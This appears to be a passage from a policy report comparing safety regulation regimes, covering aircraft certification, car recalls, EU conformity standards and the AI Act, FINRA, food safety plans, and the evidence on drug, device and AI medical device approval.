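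The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency lacked adequate guidance on adding new technology to an old model, and its offices did not share information well.

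Delegation made this worse. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act for the FAA, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff supervised them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure". In 2020, 43 per cent of the FAA employees who answered a draft survey thought the agency delegated too much. Without delegation, the FAA would need many more engineers, and some of the best experts on an aircraft will always work for the company that designed it. But those experts depend on that company for their pay and promotion.

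The MAX is weaker evidence about failures that nobody could have foreseen, because people had thought of the failure that killed 346 passengers and crew. In 2015 an authorised representative at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing, and in 2016 one raised the danger of repeated activations, but this knowledge did not reach officials who could have stopped the aircraft. The 787 batteries are a better example of experts who examined a new technology and misjudged how it could fail.

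Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it at airliner manufacturers, and the law makes it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The FAA also may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Other parts of the reform have moved slowly, and the inspector general's office still lists its recommendation to update the rule on changed designs as open. The FAA still delegates some work to manufacturers. In September 2025 it let Boeing's staff again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with its own inspectors.

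### Software that learns

DO-178C's methods fit machine learning badly. For example, a neural network might have to find the runway in camera pictures. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a runway, so programmers train the network on thousands of labelled pictures. The network contains millions of numbers, and none of them corresponds to a requirement that an inspector could trace. The tests for decisions don't help much either, because the network does nearly the same multiplications for every picture. A few pictures can therefore exercise all the code without showing what the network will do when snow covers the runway.

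In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe the behaviour of systems trained on data fully through requirements, as they do for conventional systems. It therefore also wants evidence about the data and the training. An applicant would have to define the system's operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and test whether the system still performs well on new or disturbed inputs. Monitoring would continue in service. A software tool may need no approval of its own if people independently verify everything it produces.

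EASA sorts these systems into three levels by their relationship to the human user. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by helping a pilot analyse information, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications, which cover Levels 1 and 2 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The FAA, Boeing and Amazon belonged to the group that helped develop them (Halldale, *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*). A draft guide from June 2026 extends to Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The first uses will probably be modest. Dubois expected runway-overrun warnings to come first (*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

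In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and proposes to start with low-risk uses. A fixed system is easier to certify because inspectors test the same version that flies. Both agencies also assume that a system has a defined job. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants what a system should not be used for. That question is manageable for a runway detector but very hard to answer for a general-purpose model.

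### Is it lighter than drug approval?

Certification is also a gate, because neither an airliner nor a new drug can enter use without the regulator's approval. Aviation differs from drug approval on the other four questions that separate safety regimes. The FAA writes most of its requirements before the company starts, while a drug company has to meet a broad test of safety and effectiveness in a field where nobody can specify a good molecule in advance. The evidence for an aircraft consists mostly of calculations and engineering tests. Aviation doesn't need randomized trials, because engineers can predict how a wing will bend far better than biologists can predict what a molecule will do in a human body. Delegation clearly makes aviation lighter. Control after release is formally stronger than for drugs, because the FAA knows where each aircraft is and can ground them all in a day, although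 the months between the two MAX crashes show that it may hesitate to do so.

Aircraft certification isn't much faster than drug approval. The FAA expects certifying a new type of aircraft to take five to nine years. The 787 took eight, from 2003 to 2011, and even the 737 MAX, an amended design, took five. Human trials and FDA review of a drug take roughly three to eight years.

A new airliner costs far more to develop than a drug. Outside estimates for the 787 start at about $15 billion, compared with $1 billion to $2.6 billion for an approved drug, including the cost of failed drugs. Most of the $15 billion would have gone on design and tooling under any regulator, and Boeing does not publish the share spent on certification. The government's part was small by comparison, with FAA staff spending about 200,000 hours on the 787, or about 110 people working for a year.

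The larger difference is the risk of failure. Most drugs fail in human trials, whereas an established manufacturer that launches an airliner can expect to get its certificate, perhaps years late. The manufacturer knows most of the requirements and can redesign whatever doesn't meet them. Newcomers have less reason for confidence. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries spent about a trillion yen on a regional jet and flew it for more than 3,900 hours, but gave up in 2023 without a type certificate.

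## Which regimes let a product be sold without a government's consent?

Mitsubishi could not deliver its jet without a type certificate. American carmakers don't need a government's consent before they sell, and neither does a company that sells a video doorbell in the European Union, adds a feature to an American trading app or ships smoked salmon from an American plant. These companies still have to follow rules, and a regulator can act against them afterwards.

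### Cars in the United States

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, writes standards for brakes, seat belts, airbags and other equipment. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. A manufacturer must take "reasonable care" when it certifies its cars, according to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026). It doesn't have to crash-test a car before certifying it. SEMA, a trade association for makers of car accessories, says engineering analyses and computer simulations can also support a certification.

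NHTSA picks the vehicles for its own tests at random, according to its *OVSC Mission*. It also receives more than 45,000 complaints a year, and manufacturers must send it quarterly reports on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five days, then notify the owners and offer a remedy, usually free of charge.

Self-certification allows for unusual designs. A notice by NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the agency's test procedures govern only its own tests, so a manufacturer need not design a vehicle to suit them. This could help the maker of a driverless shuttle with no steering wheel, for example. But if NHTSA can't run its usual test, it will find it harder to check the manufacturer's claim that the vehicle complies.

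### Why NHTSA turned to recalls

When Congress passed the Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, it expected to improve safety mainly through standards. NHTSA was supposed to use them to make carmakers develop safety technology they would not have developed otherwise. Congress added the power over recalls almost as an afterthought, because broken parts caused few crashes. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing ambitious standards and was concentrating on recalls. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst blame the courts above all for this shift, and to a lesser extent Congress and the White House, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*.

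Carmakers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence that the required technology worked in the real world. NHTSA often had none, because it was trying to bring the technology into use.

For example, NHTSA wanted cars to protect people who didn't buckle up, with airbags or automatic belts. In 1972 a court struck down most of the rule because it found that the test method wasn't objective enough. The ruling left in place another device, which stopped the car from starting until the occupants fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned it, although safety advocates estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year. The same law strengthened NHTSA's power over recalls.

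Recall cases were much easier for NHTSA to win. The agency only had to show that a part important for safety had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It didn't have to explain the failure or prove that anyone had been hurt. Manufacturers recalled 162 million vehicles and items of equipment between 1966 and 1985, and 641 million over the next 30 years.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, disputed this history before a Senate committee in 2013, arguing that the data did not support claims of a slowdown in rulemaking and a surge in recalls. The recall figures support Mashaw and Harfst, since the annual number of recalled vehicles grew about twice as fast as the number on the road. Their best reply on rulemaking is that a count of rules doesn't show what the rules require. NHTSA has issued more standards since about 2000, but most of them require equipment carmakers were already installing,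 such as electronic stability control.

### What recalls can and cannot fix

A recall can deal with dangers that appear only after years of use. The propellant in airbags made by the Japanese company Takata deteriorated in heat and humidity, until some inflators exploded and sprayed metal at the cars' occupants. A crash test of a new car would not have revealed this. Recalls eventually covered tens of millions of vehicles, and in 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion. But the recalls began only after people had died, and about a quarter of recalled vehicles in the United States never get the repair.

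Nobody has shown convincingly that vehicle recalls as a whole are worth their cost, which Mashaw and Harfst put at roughly $4 billion a year. Vehicle failures not caused by poor maintenance account for less than one per cent of crashes. One study estimated that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10 per cent, but critics say it did not account for other possible causes.

Recalls are also a poor remedy for a danger that a whole industry shares. In the 1980s NHTSA tried to force General Motors to recall cars whose rear wheels tended to lock under braking. A court refused to order the recall, partly because comparable cars from other companies were no better. To make all cars brake more safely, NHTSA had to write a standard.

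Writing a safety standard can take a long time. NHTSA began work on one for electric vehicles in 1991 and issued it in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*. Carmakers could sell electric cars in the meantime. To modernise its rules, the agency is now considering having a small number of companies and other interested parties negotiate the drafts, Mobility Engineering Technology's *WCX* (2026) reports. This would use the industry's knowledge but also give companies more influence over the standards they have to meet.

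### A doorbell in the European Union

Many EU product laws state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. For example, the law requires an internet-connected doorbell camera to protect its users' personal data, but does not specify how long a password should be or how the device should install updates.

European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write the detailed technical standards. They are private organisations, and companies supply many of the experts on their committees. If the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet the standard gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume they meet the legal requirements it covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

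The manufacturer collects its evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on the product. On most goods, the CE mark is therefore the manufacturer's own claim that the product meets EU requirements. National authorities can inspect products on the market and order companies to withdraw them.

Riskier goods need an outside check. The maker of a pacemaker, for example, must get a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, which creates a conflict of interest like the one at Boeing.

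The doorbell falls between these cases. Its maker can assess the product's cybersecurity itself if it fully applies a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has listed. Otherwise it needs a notified body to do the assessment. No such standard existed until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment, according to Smith, who writes about AI standards. When the Commission accepted the new standard, it withheld the presumption of conformity from products that people can use without setting a password.

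### The late standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act follows the same pattern for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. They were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that by April the two bodies expected to finish in 2026. Smith attributes the delay partly to the size and diversity of the committee, which had to reach a consensus. The Commission had also requested standards on matters that had no established practice. Standards in other fields can be slow too, and the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade.

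In October 2025 the boards of both organisations agreed to let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut some of the usual stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission still has to check the published standards against the Act before they can give a presumption of conformity.

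The duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU postponed these legal protections largely because the technical documents for applying them weren't ready. American electric cars went on sale before their standard was in place for a similar reason.

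Outsiders have also found it hard to see who is shaping the AI standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, raised questions about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. According to an article on the AI Standards Hub, following the work had required access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments from minutes and drafts. The people with the time and money to take part often work for companies the standards will bind.

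### Wall Street's private regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation, regulates American stockbrokers. Almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to it, and members' fees provide most of its budget of more than $1 billion a year. FINRA writes rules, sets exams for brokers and inspects firms. It can fine, suspend or expel members.

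The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Most new FINRA rules need the SEC's approval, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a court. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised.

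US brokerage regulation is stricter for firms than for products. A new brokerage has to register with the SEC and pass FINRA's membership review before it can operate, but it can usually add a feature to its trading app without asking either for approval.

Robinhood, which runs a trading app, used software to decide which customers could trade options, a risky kind of investment. The software approved thousands of people who did not qualify. In March 2020 the app also broke down while share prices were moving sharply, and customers could not trade. In June 2021, more than a year after the breakdown, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine to date, and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million to customers.

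FINRA's model appeals to some AI executives, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar body for frontier AI. But FINRA has power over brokers because they can't do business without its approval. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, similarly argues in TechCentral that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries or banks that ignored them faced real penalties.

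### When a company writes its own rules

To prevent food poisoning from smoked salmon, a government can require a particular refrigerator, limit the bacteria in the finished fish, or require the plant to work out how its fish might become dangerous and what it will do about it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this last approach management-based regulation. They recommend it mainly where officials cannot easily measure the result and companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all. Food meets both conditions because no two plants are alike and fresh products may have to ship before the laboratory results arrive.

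The American rules for fish, meat and poultry use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Under this method, a salmon plant charts its production process and lists what could go wrong at each step. It then picks the steps where it can control a danger and sets a limit for each. It might decide to keep the cold store below 4°C, have a worker record the temperature every hour, and throw away fish that gets too warm. It has to keep records and correct the plan if it fails. The plant doesn't need approval for its plan in the United States, though Canada requires approval for fish processors.

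A company knows its own equipment better than any inspector does, so when it lists hazards, it can leave out those that would be expensive to fix and that inspectors are unlikely to notice. In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them and incomplete hazard lists in 42. Inspectors work in meat plants every day, but most lacked the training to judge the plants' hazard plans. Fish plants got about one visit a year, and in roughly half of those visits the production line the inspector wanted to see wasn't running.

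Food still seems to have become safer. After the new rules took effect, Salmonella contamination fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the type of meat. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons do not rule out other causes. Massachusetts, for example, required companies to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals, and toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent in nine years. But many neighbouring states without such a law also did better than the national average. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that the approach deserves more use but is too unreliable to be society's main way of protecting the environment. Several US states now apply it to AI by requiring frontier developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

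### Liability and insurance

Under any of these regimes, an injured person can usually sue. In 2010 Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died when her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. Her parents sued General Motors, and an engineer working for their lawyer found that the company had changed the ignition switch without changing its part number. The older switch could slip out of position and shut off the engine, which also disabled the airbags. NHTSA had twice considered a formal investigation of the airbag failures and decided against it. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

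Lawsuits can therefore uncover facts that a regulator has missed, and the fear of them makes companies more careful even where no standard exists. They work less well when victims can't show who caused the harm, as often happens with pollution, or when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. A company worth $5 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage, for example, stands to lose only a twentieth of that amount.

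Insurance can fill part of this gap. An insurer may charge more for a dangerous plant or send engineers to inspect it, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using insurers' engineers to check chemical companies' risk plans. An insurer has a better reason to be strict than an ordinary auditor does, because it has to pay if the plant explodes. But it needs a record of past accidents to set a sensible price, and that record may be very short for a new technology.

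## What have strict and lighter regimes cost and prevented?

Researchers can use decades of records on drugs, medical devices and aircraft to estimate what regulation costs and what it prevents. The most useful studies compare similar products under stricter and lighter rules. They can rarely compare strict rules with no rules, because nearly every product they cover had to meet some safety requirement.

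### New drugs before and after 1962

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this fall the 1962 amendments had caused. He built a statistical model on data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from prescription sales. The model fitted those years well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

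The fall in new drugs would have been welcome if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors found out the truth. But a typical new drug roughly kept its market share over four years. He then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs and what they did pay. By this measure, each year's new drugs were worth about $491 million before the amendments and $82 million afterwards. After subtracting the savings on useless drugs, he concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

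The weakest step in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that doctors and patients learn from experience whether a drug works. A migraine patient who improves after taking a useless pill may credit the pill. Peltzman's own data also give some support to the other side. The American Medical Association doubted the effectiveness or value of 16 of the 80 drugs it evaluated from 1960–62, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. He dismissed the difference because he estimated that the money wasted on such drugs was small. By 1984, the FDA had judged roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 products from before 1962 to be ineffective, although many of those were combinations of older ingredients, not the new compounds Peltzman studied.

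Other factors may also have contributed to the decline in new drugs after 1962. Thalidomide had made companies more cautious, and the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in Britain too, though less steeply. Peltzman left drug safety to a separate study, so his figure of 5 to 10 per cent excludes any poisonings that the stricter rules prevented. His evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs is much stronger than his evidence that this left patients worse off.

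In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan estimated that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, because it improved health and helped the whole economy. This is good evidence for deciding quickly in an emergency. It is less useful for judging whether to approve products on weaker evidence, because the vaccine trials were large.

### The drug lag

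The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many as Britain between 1966 and 1971. Peltzman took these figures from William Wardell, a pharmacologist whose comparisons made the "drug lag" a political issue. Peltzman thought they understated the problem, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and the American rules therefore probably discouraged some drugs in both countries.

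Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, show how such a lag could both harm and protect patients. British doctors could prescribe several of them years before American doctors could. In 1981 the FDA approved one, timolol, for people who had survived a heart attack, and said that it could save thousands of lives a year. Critics concluded that thousands of people had died for each year of delay. But the large Norwegian trial that established timolol's benefit had appeared only that April. Britain had also allowed practolol, a beta-blocker never sold in the United States, which damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens before its maker withdrew it.

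The lag behind Europe later disappeared. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that, for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the median review time was 322 days at the FDA and 366 days at the European Medicines Agency. Of 190 drugs approved in both places, 64 per cent reached the American market first. Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, so this requirement alone cannot explain the earlier lag. Staffing explains a large part of the difference. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions.

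### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

No law forces the FDA to meet these review deadlines, but Congress considers the agency's record when it renews the fees. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn suspected that reviewers were rushing to finish on time, so they compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with all the others. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the other 216.

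The FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes a letter in which Carpenter admitted them but said that the FDA's records contained errors too. His corrected figures, which Fierce Healthcare also reported, were 15 per cent of 88 drugs and 5 per cent of 226. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified drugs could change the result considerably.

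The pattern may also arise because reviewers take until the deadline over drugs with unclear evidence, and such drugs may be more likely to cause trouble however long the review lasts. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the pattern again in a larger study. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study had left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained clear errors. All three worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the answer but also knew its own records best.

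A separate study by Downing and colleagues (2017) gives Carpenter some support. It followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. Seventy-one, or 32 per cent, had a new safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent warning on the label or a public alert. Drugs approved close to a deadline had nearly twice the rate of these problems. But drugs the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had under half the rate of the rest, so a fast review was not in itself the danger. A quick review probably often means the evidence was clear.

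The 32 per cent is not a failure rate for the FDA, because only three of the 222 drugs left the market and trials before approval cannot catch every safety problem. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including at least one case.

Faster reviews also help people if the drugs work. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker decisions under the fee system had gained patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost, but they counted only harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, not from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning.

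### The same stent in America and Europe

Medical devices allow a better comparison than drugs, because the same product has often faced two regimes at once. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. Between 2004 and 2013, the European Union required a private certifier, called a notified body, to certify that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it worked, which usually meant a large randomised trial.

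European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it 10 months earlier. The stents that never reached America made up only 23 per cent of those European doctors used, so the difference in choice was smaller in practice than it sounds. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85 per cent of the stents that the FDA approved, with an average of 1,313 patients, compared with 20 per cent and 280 patients for the stents sold only in Europe.

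Grennan and Town looked at whether doctors used this extra evidence. When a stent was going through an American trial, its use in European hospitals grew and became steadier. Stents without such a trial showed neither change. European doctors were evidently learning from tests that the FDA had required. Grennan and Town estimated that patients and companies together would do best if trials lasted 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required. American policy was close to this, and the EU's was too lax. They calculated that Europeans would have been 6.4 per cent worse off if the United States had tested as little as the EU did.

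This is probably the best evidence that a strict regime's benefits can outweigh its drawbacks, but it concerns a single product. The result depends heavily on how much stents vary in quality. If they had varied half as much, almost no extra testing would have been worthwhile under the model. Grennan and Town treated the range of stents already invented as fixed, so they could not measure whether strict rules discourage invention. They also could not compare levels of safety regulation, because both regimes required proof of safety.

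Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) studied the safety of 309 heart, bone and nerve devices. Of those approved first in Europe, 27 per cent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States. Part of this difference may have arisen because the FDA could learn about failures in European patients before deciding whether to approve a device.

### When the FDA moves a device to a lighter class

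Sometimes the FDA decides that a type of device no longer needs such strict rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used these decisions to study what strict rules had held back. He compared each reclassified type with similar types that were not reclassified, before and after the change. Some types, such as soft contact lenses for daytime wear, moved from Class III (full premarket approval) to Class II (usually 510(k) clearance). Others, such as tubing for ventilators, moved from Class II to Class I and no longer needed any review.

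| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Rose to between about 2.4 and 4.4 times the earlier level, with new device submissions | Up 62 per cent, but not a statistically clear result in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Seven times as many, from a base of one every ten years | Up 72 per cent |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32 per cent |
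| Serious injuries and deaths | No statistically clear change; hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61 to 71 per cent; deaths probably fell too |

Small companies and newcomers gained most when devices moved from Class III to Class II. The companies with the least experience of the FDA submitted about 850 per cent more new devices after the move, and the most experienced about 50 per cent more. Strict rules had therefore been protecting established companies from competition. A study by Ariel Stern is consistent with this. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, she found that the first device of its kind spends about 34 per cent longer in approval than the first one to follow it. Stern put the cost of this delay at 7 per cent of the pioneer's expected lifetime revenue, and smaller companies were less likely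 to go first.

Rogers uses liability to explain the surprising fall in injuries after all review ended. In the 1990s, a company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing to its FDA clearance. Once the device moved to Class I, the company lost this defence and had more reason to make the product safer. Two further results fit his explanation. Injuries fell less for devices made by small companies, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy. Safety also did not improve when the FDA relaxed its rules in 2015 for devices that already lacked this defence.

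These results are limited partly because the FDA moved only 12 types of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It chose types that it already considered relatively safe, so Rogers could not tell what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a randomly chosen device. Most of his safety figures count reports to the FDA without adjusting for how many people used the device. Deaths were rare, at one every five years for a typical type of Class II device, so a few cases could change the estimate.

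The technology's age also mattered. Rogers estimated that moving a device from Class III to Class II made it less safe if the technology was younger than about 30 years, and safer if it was older. For a move from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data. They are less convincing than the reason behind them, which is that companies and regulators need time to find out how a product fails before they can write good standards for it.

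### What recalls can show

Whether fully approved devices have a better recall record than those cleared through 510(k) depends on how researchers count recalls. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most dangerous. Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 71 per cent of them, and fully approved devices for 19 per cent. But the FDA clears far more devices than it approves, so these shares do not show which route is safer.

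Dubin and colleagues (2021) found recalls for about 27 per cent of the devices that received full approval between 2008 and 2017, and for about 11 per cent of those cleared through 510(k). The devices that went through full approval were more dangerous to begin with. A replacement heart valve has more potentially fatal faults than a powered wheelchair, and its maker and doctors watch it more closely. A recall also requires somebody to find the fault and act on it, so a low recall rate can mean that few people looked for faults.

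### AI-enabled medical devices

The nearest case to AI is medical software that learns from data, such as a program that looks for signs of a stroke in a brain scan. Nearly all such products in the United States have come through the 510(k) route. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 of them and found that companies had recalled 60, in 182 events. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical test ought to catch. Recalls were more common where the company had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on data from real patients.

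The link between missing tests and recalls may have other causes. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. These companies may test less because investors want quick results, or their products may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice faults. Still, many devices reached patients with little published evidence. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for clinical validation of 521 authorised AI devices and found none for 226. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

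Critics of the FDA worry more about the products that Americans cannot get. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, two doctors cite a review that found that 97 per cent of a group of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU and 8 per cent in the United States. They also say that the FDA had authorised one of 26 AI products sold in Europe and Britain for examining tissue samples. One program for reading chest X-rays can report 124 kinds of finding abroad but only five in the United States. Its maker, Harrison.ai, has ties to the two doctors, and the FDA had rejected its request for an easier route.

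The figure for tissue samples comes from a comparison that starts with products on sale in Europe, so it cannot show which products Europeans lack. Matthews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 AI products for tissue samples on the European and British markets and found that 24 had come to market through self-certification. Only 11 had a peer-reviewed study that tested them on data from outside their original development. Europeans had more products to choose from, but nobody has shown that this made patients healthier.

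Approval rules may also change what companies build. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *AI and Health Care* that OpenAI kept its ChatGPT Health service narrow so that it would count as a wellness product, which the FDA does not review. Cato gives no evidence of OpenAI's reasons, but companies do have that incentive. Cato says clearing even the most basic medical software costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and a review can take up to a year, by which time the developer may have a newer model. The FDA has eased this problem by letting some companies agree on future updates with it in advance.

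### Why flying became safer

Aviation has the most impressive safety record of the three industries. In 1959, when few jets were flying, American jet airliners had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures. Ten years later the rate was below 2, and in recent years it has been around 0.1. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

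Certification must deserve some of the credit for safer flying, but it is hard to say how much, because almost every airliner has been certified and there are few others to compare them with. Flying also became safer because jet engines were far more reliable than piston engines, pilots began to practise emergencies in simulators, and airlines taught junior crew members to challenge a captain who was making a mistake. After an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The device already existed, but the crash investigation helped to make it compulsory. Accident investigators and certifiers depend on each other in this way, so their effects are hard to separate.

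A comparison between countries suggests that certification explains only part of airline safety. Barnett and Reig Torra found that between 2018 and 2022, passengers in the most dangerous group of countries faced more than 30 times the risk of those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same certified Boeing and Airbus models, so the difference must come largely from training, maintenance, air traffic control and local supervision. However, the dangerous group's total includes both 737 MAX crashes.

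The effect of liability on safety is less certain in aviation than in Rogers's study of medical devices. In 1994 Congress stopped most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14 per cent when an aircraft passed this age limit. They think owners and pilots became more careful because they could no longer expect to sue the manufacturer. Patients can do little to prevent a medical device from failing, so the threat of a lawsuit against the company is more useful there.

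### Deaths that nobody can identify

When an approved drug kills people, newspapers can print the victims' names and Congress can ask the FDA why it approved the drug. A patient who dies while waiting for a drug usually doesn't know that it exists. Officials therefore have a strong reason to fear approving a harmful product (a false approval) more than rejecting or delaying a good one (a false rejection). Critics of the FDA have made this argument since the 1970s.

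However, the victims of a bad drug can be just as hard to identify. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor whose patient had one could not tell whether Vioxx had caused it. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a randomised trial clearly showed the danger. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that by then it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

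Nobody can name the people whom a trial saved, either. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, which gave doctors reason to hope it would prevent heart attacks. In a trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 people who took it died, compared with 59 in the group that did not, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. If the FDA had accepted the change in cholesterol as sufficient proof, millions of people might have taken torcetrapib.

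Approval also makes its own costs easier to measure. Researchers can count the lives a delayed drug would have saved only if a trial has shown how well the drug works, and companies often run such trials because the regulator demands them. The AI Now Institute cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Without the trials, nobody could list the good drugs that arrived late or the bad ones that were kept off the market. Comparing two countries doesn't fully isolate the effects of approval, because European doctors who used stents relied on American trials, and American rules shaped what British drug companies developed.

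On balance, the record supports requiring strong tests where users cannot tell whether a product works, and relaxing the rules once people understand how that type of product fails. The best results for lighter rules come from devices that had been in use for decades and did one job. No study here covers a regulator that removed review from a new technology whose ways of failing were not yet known.

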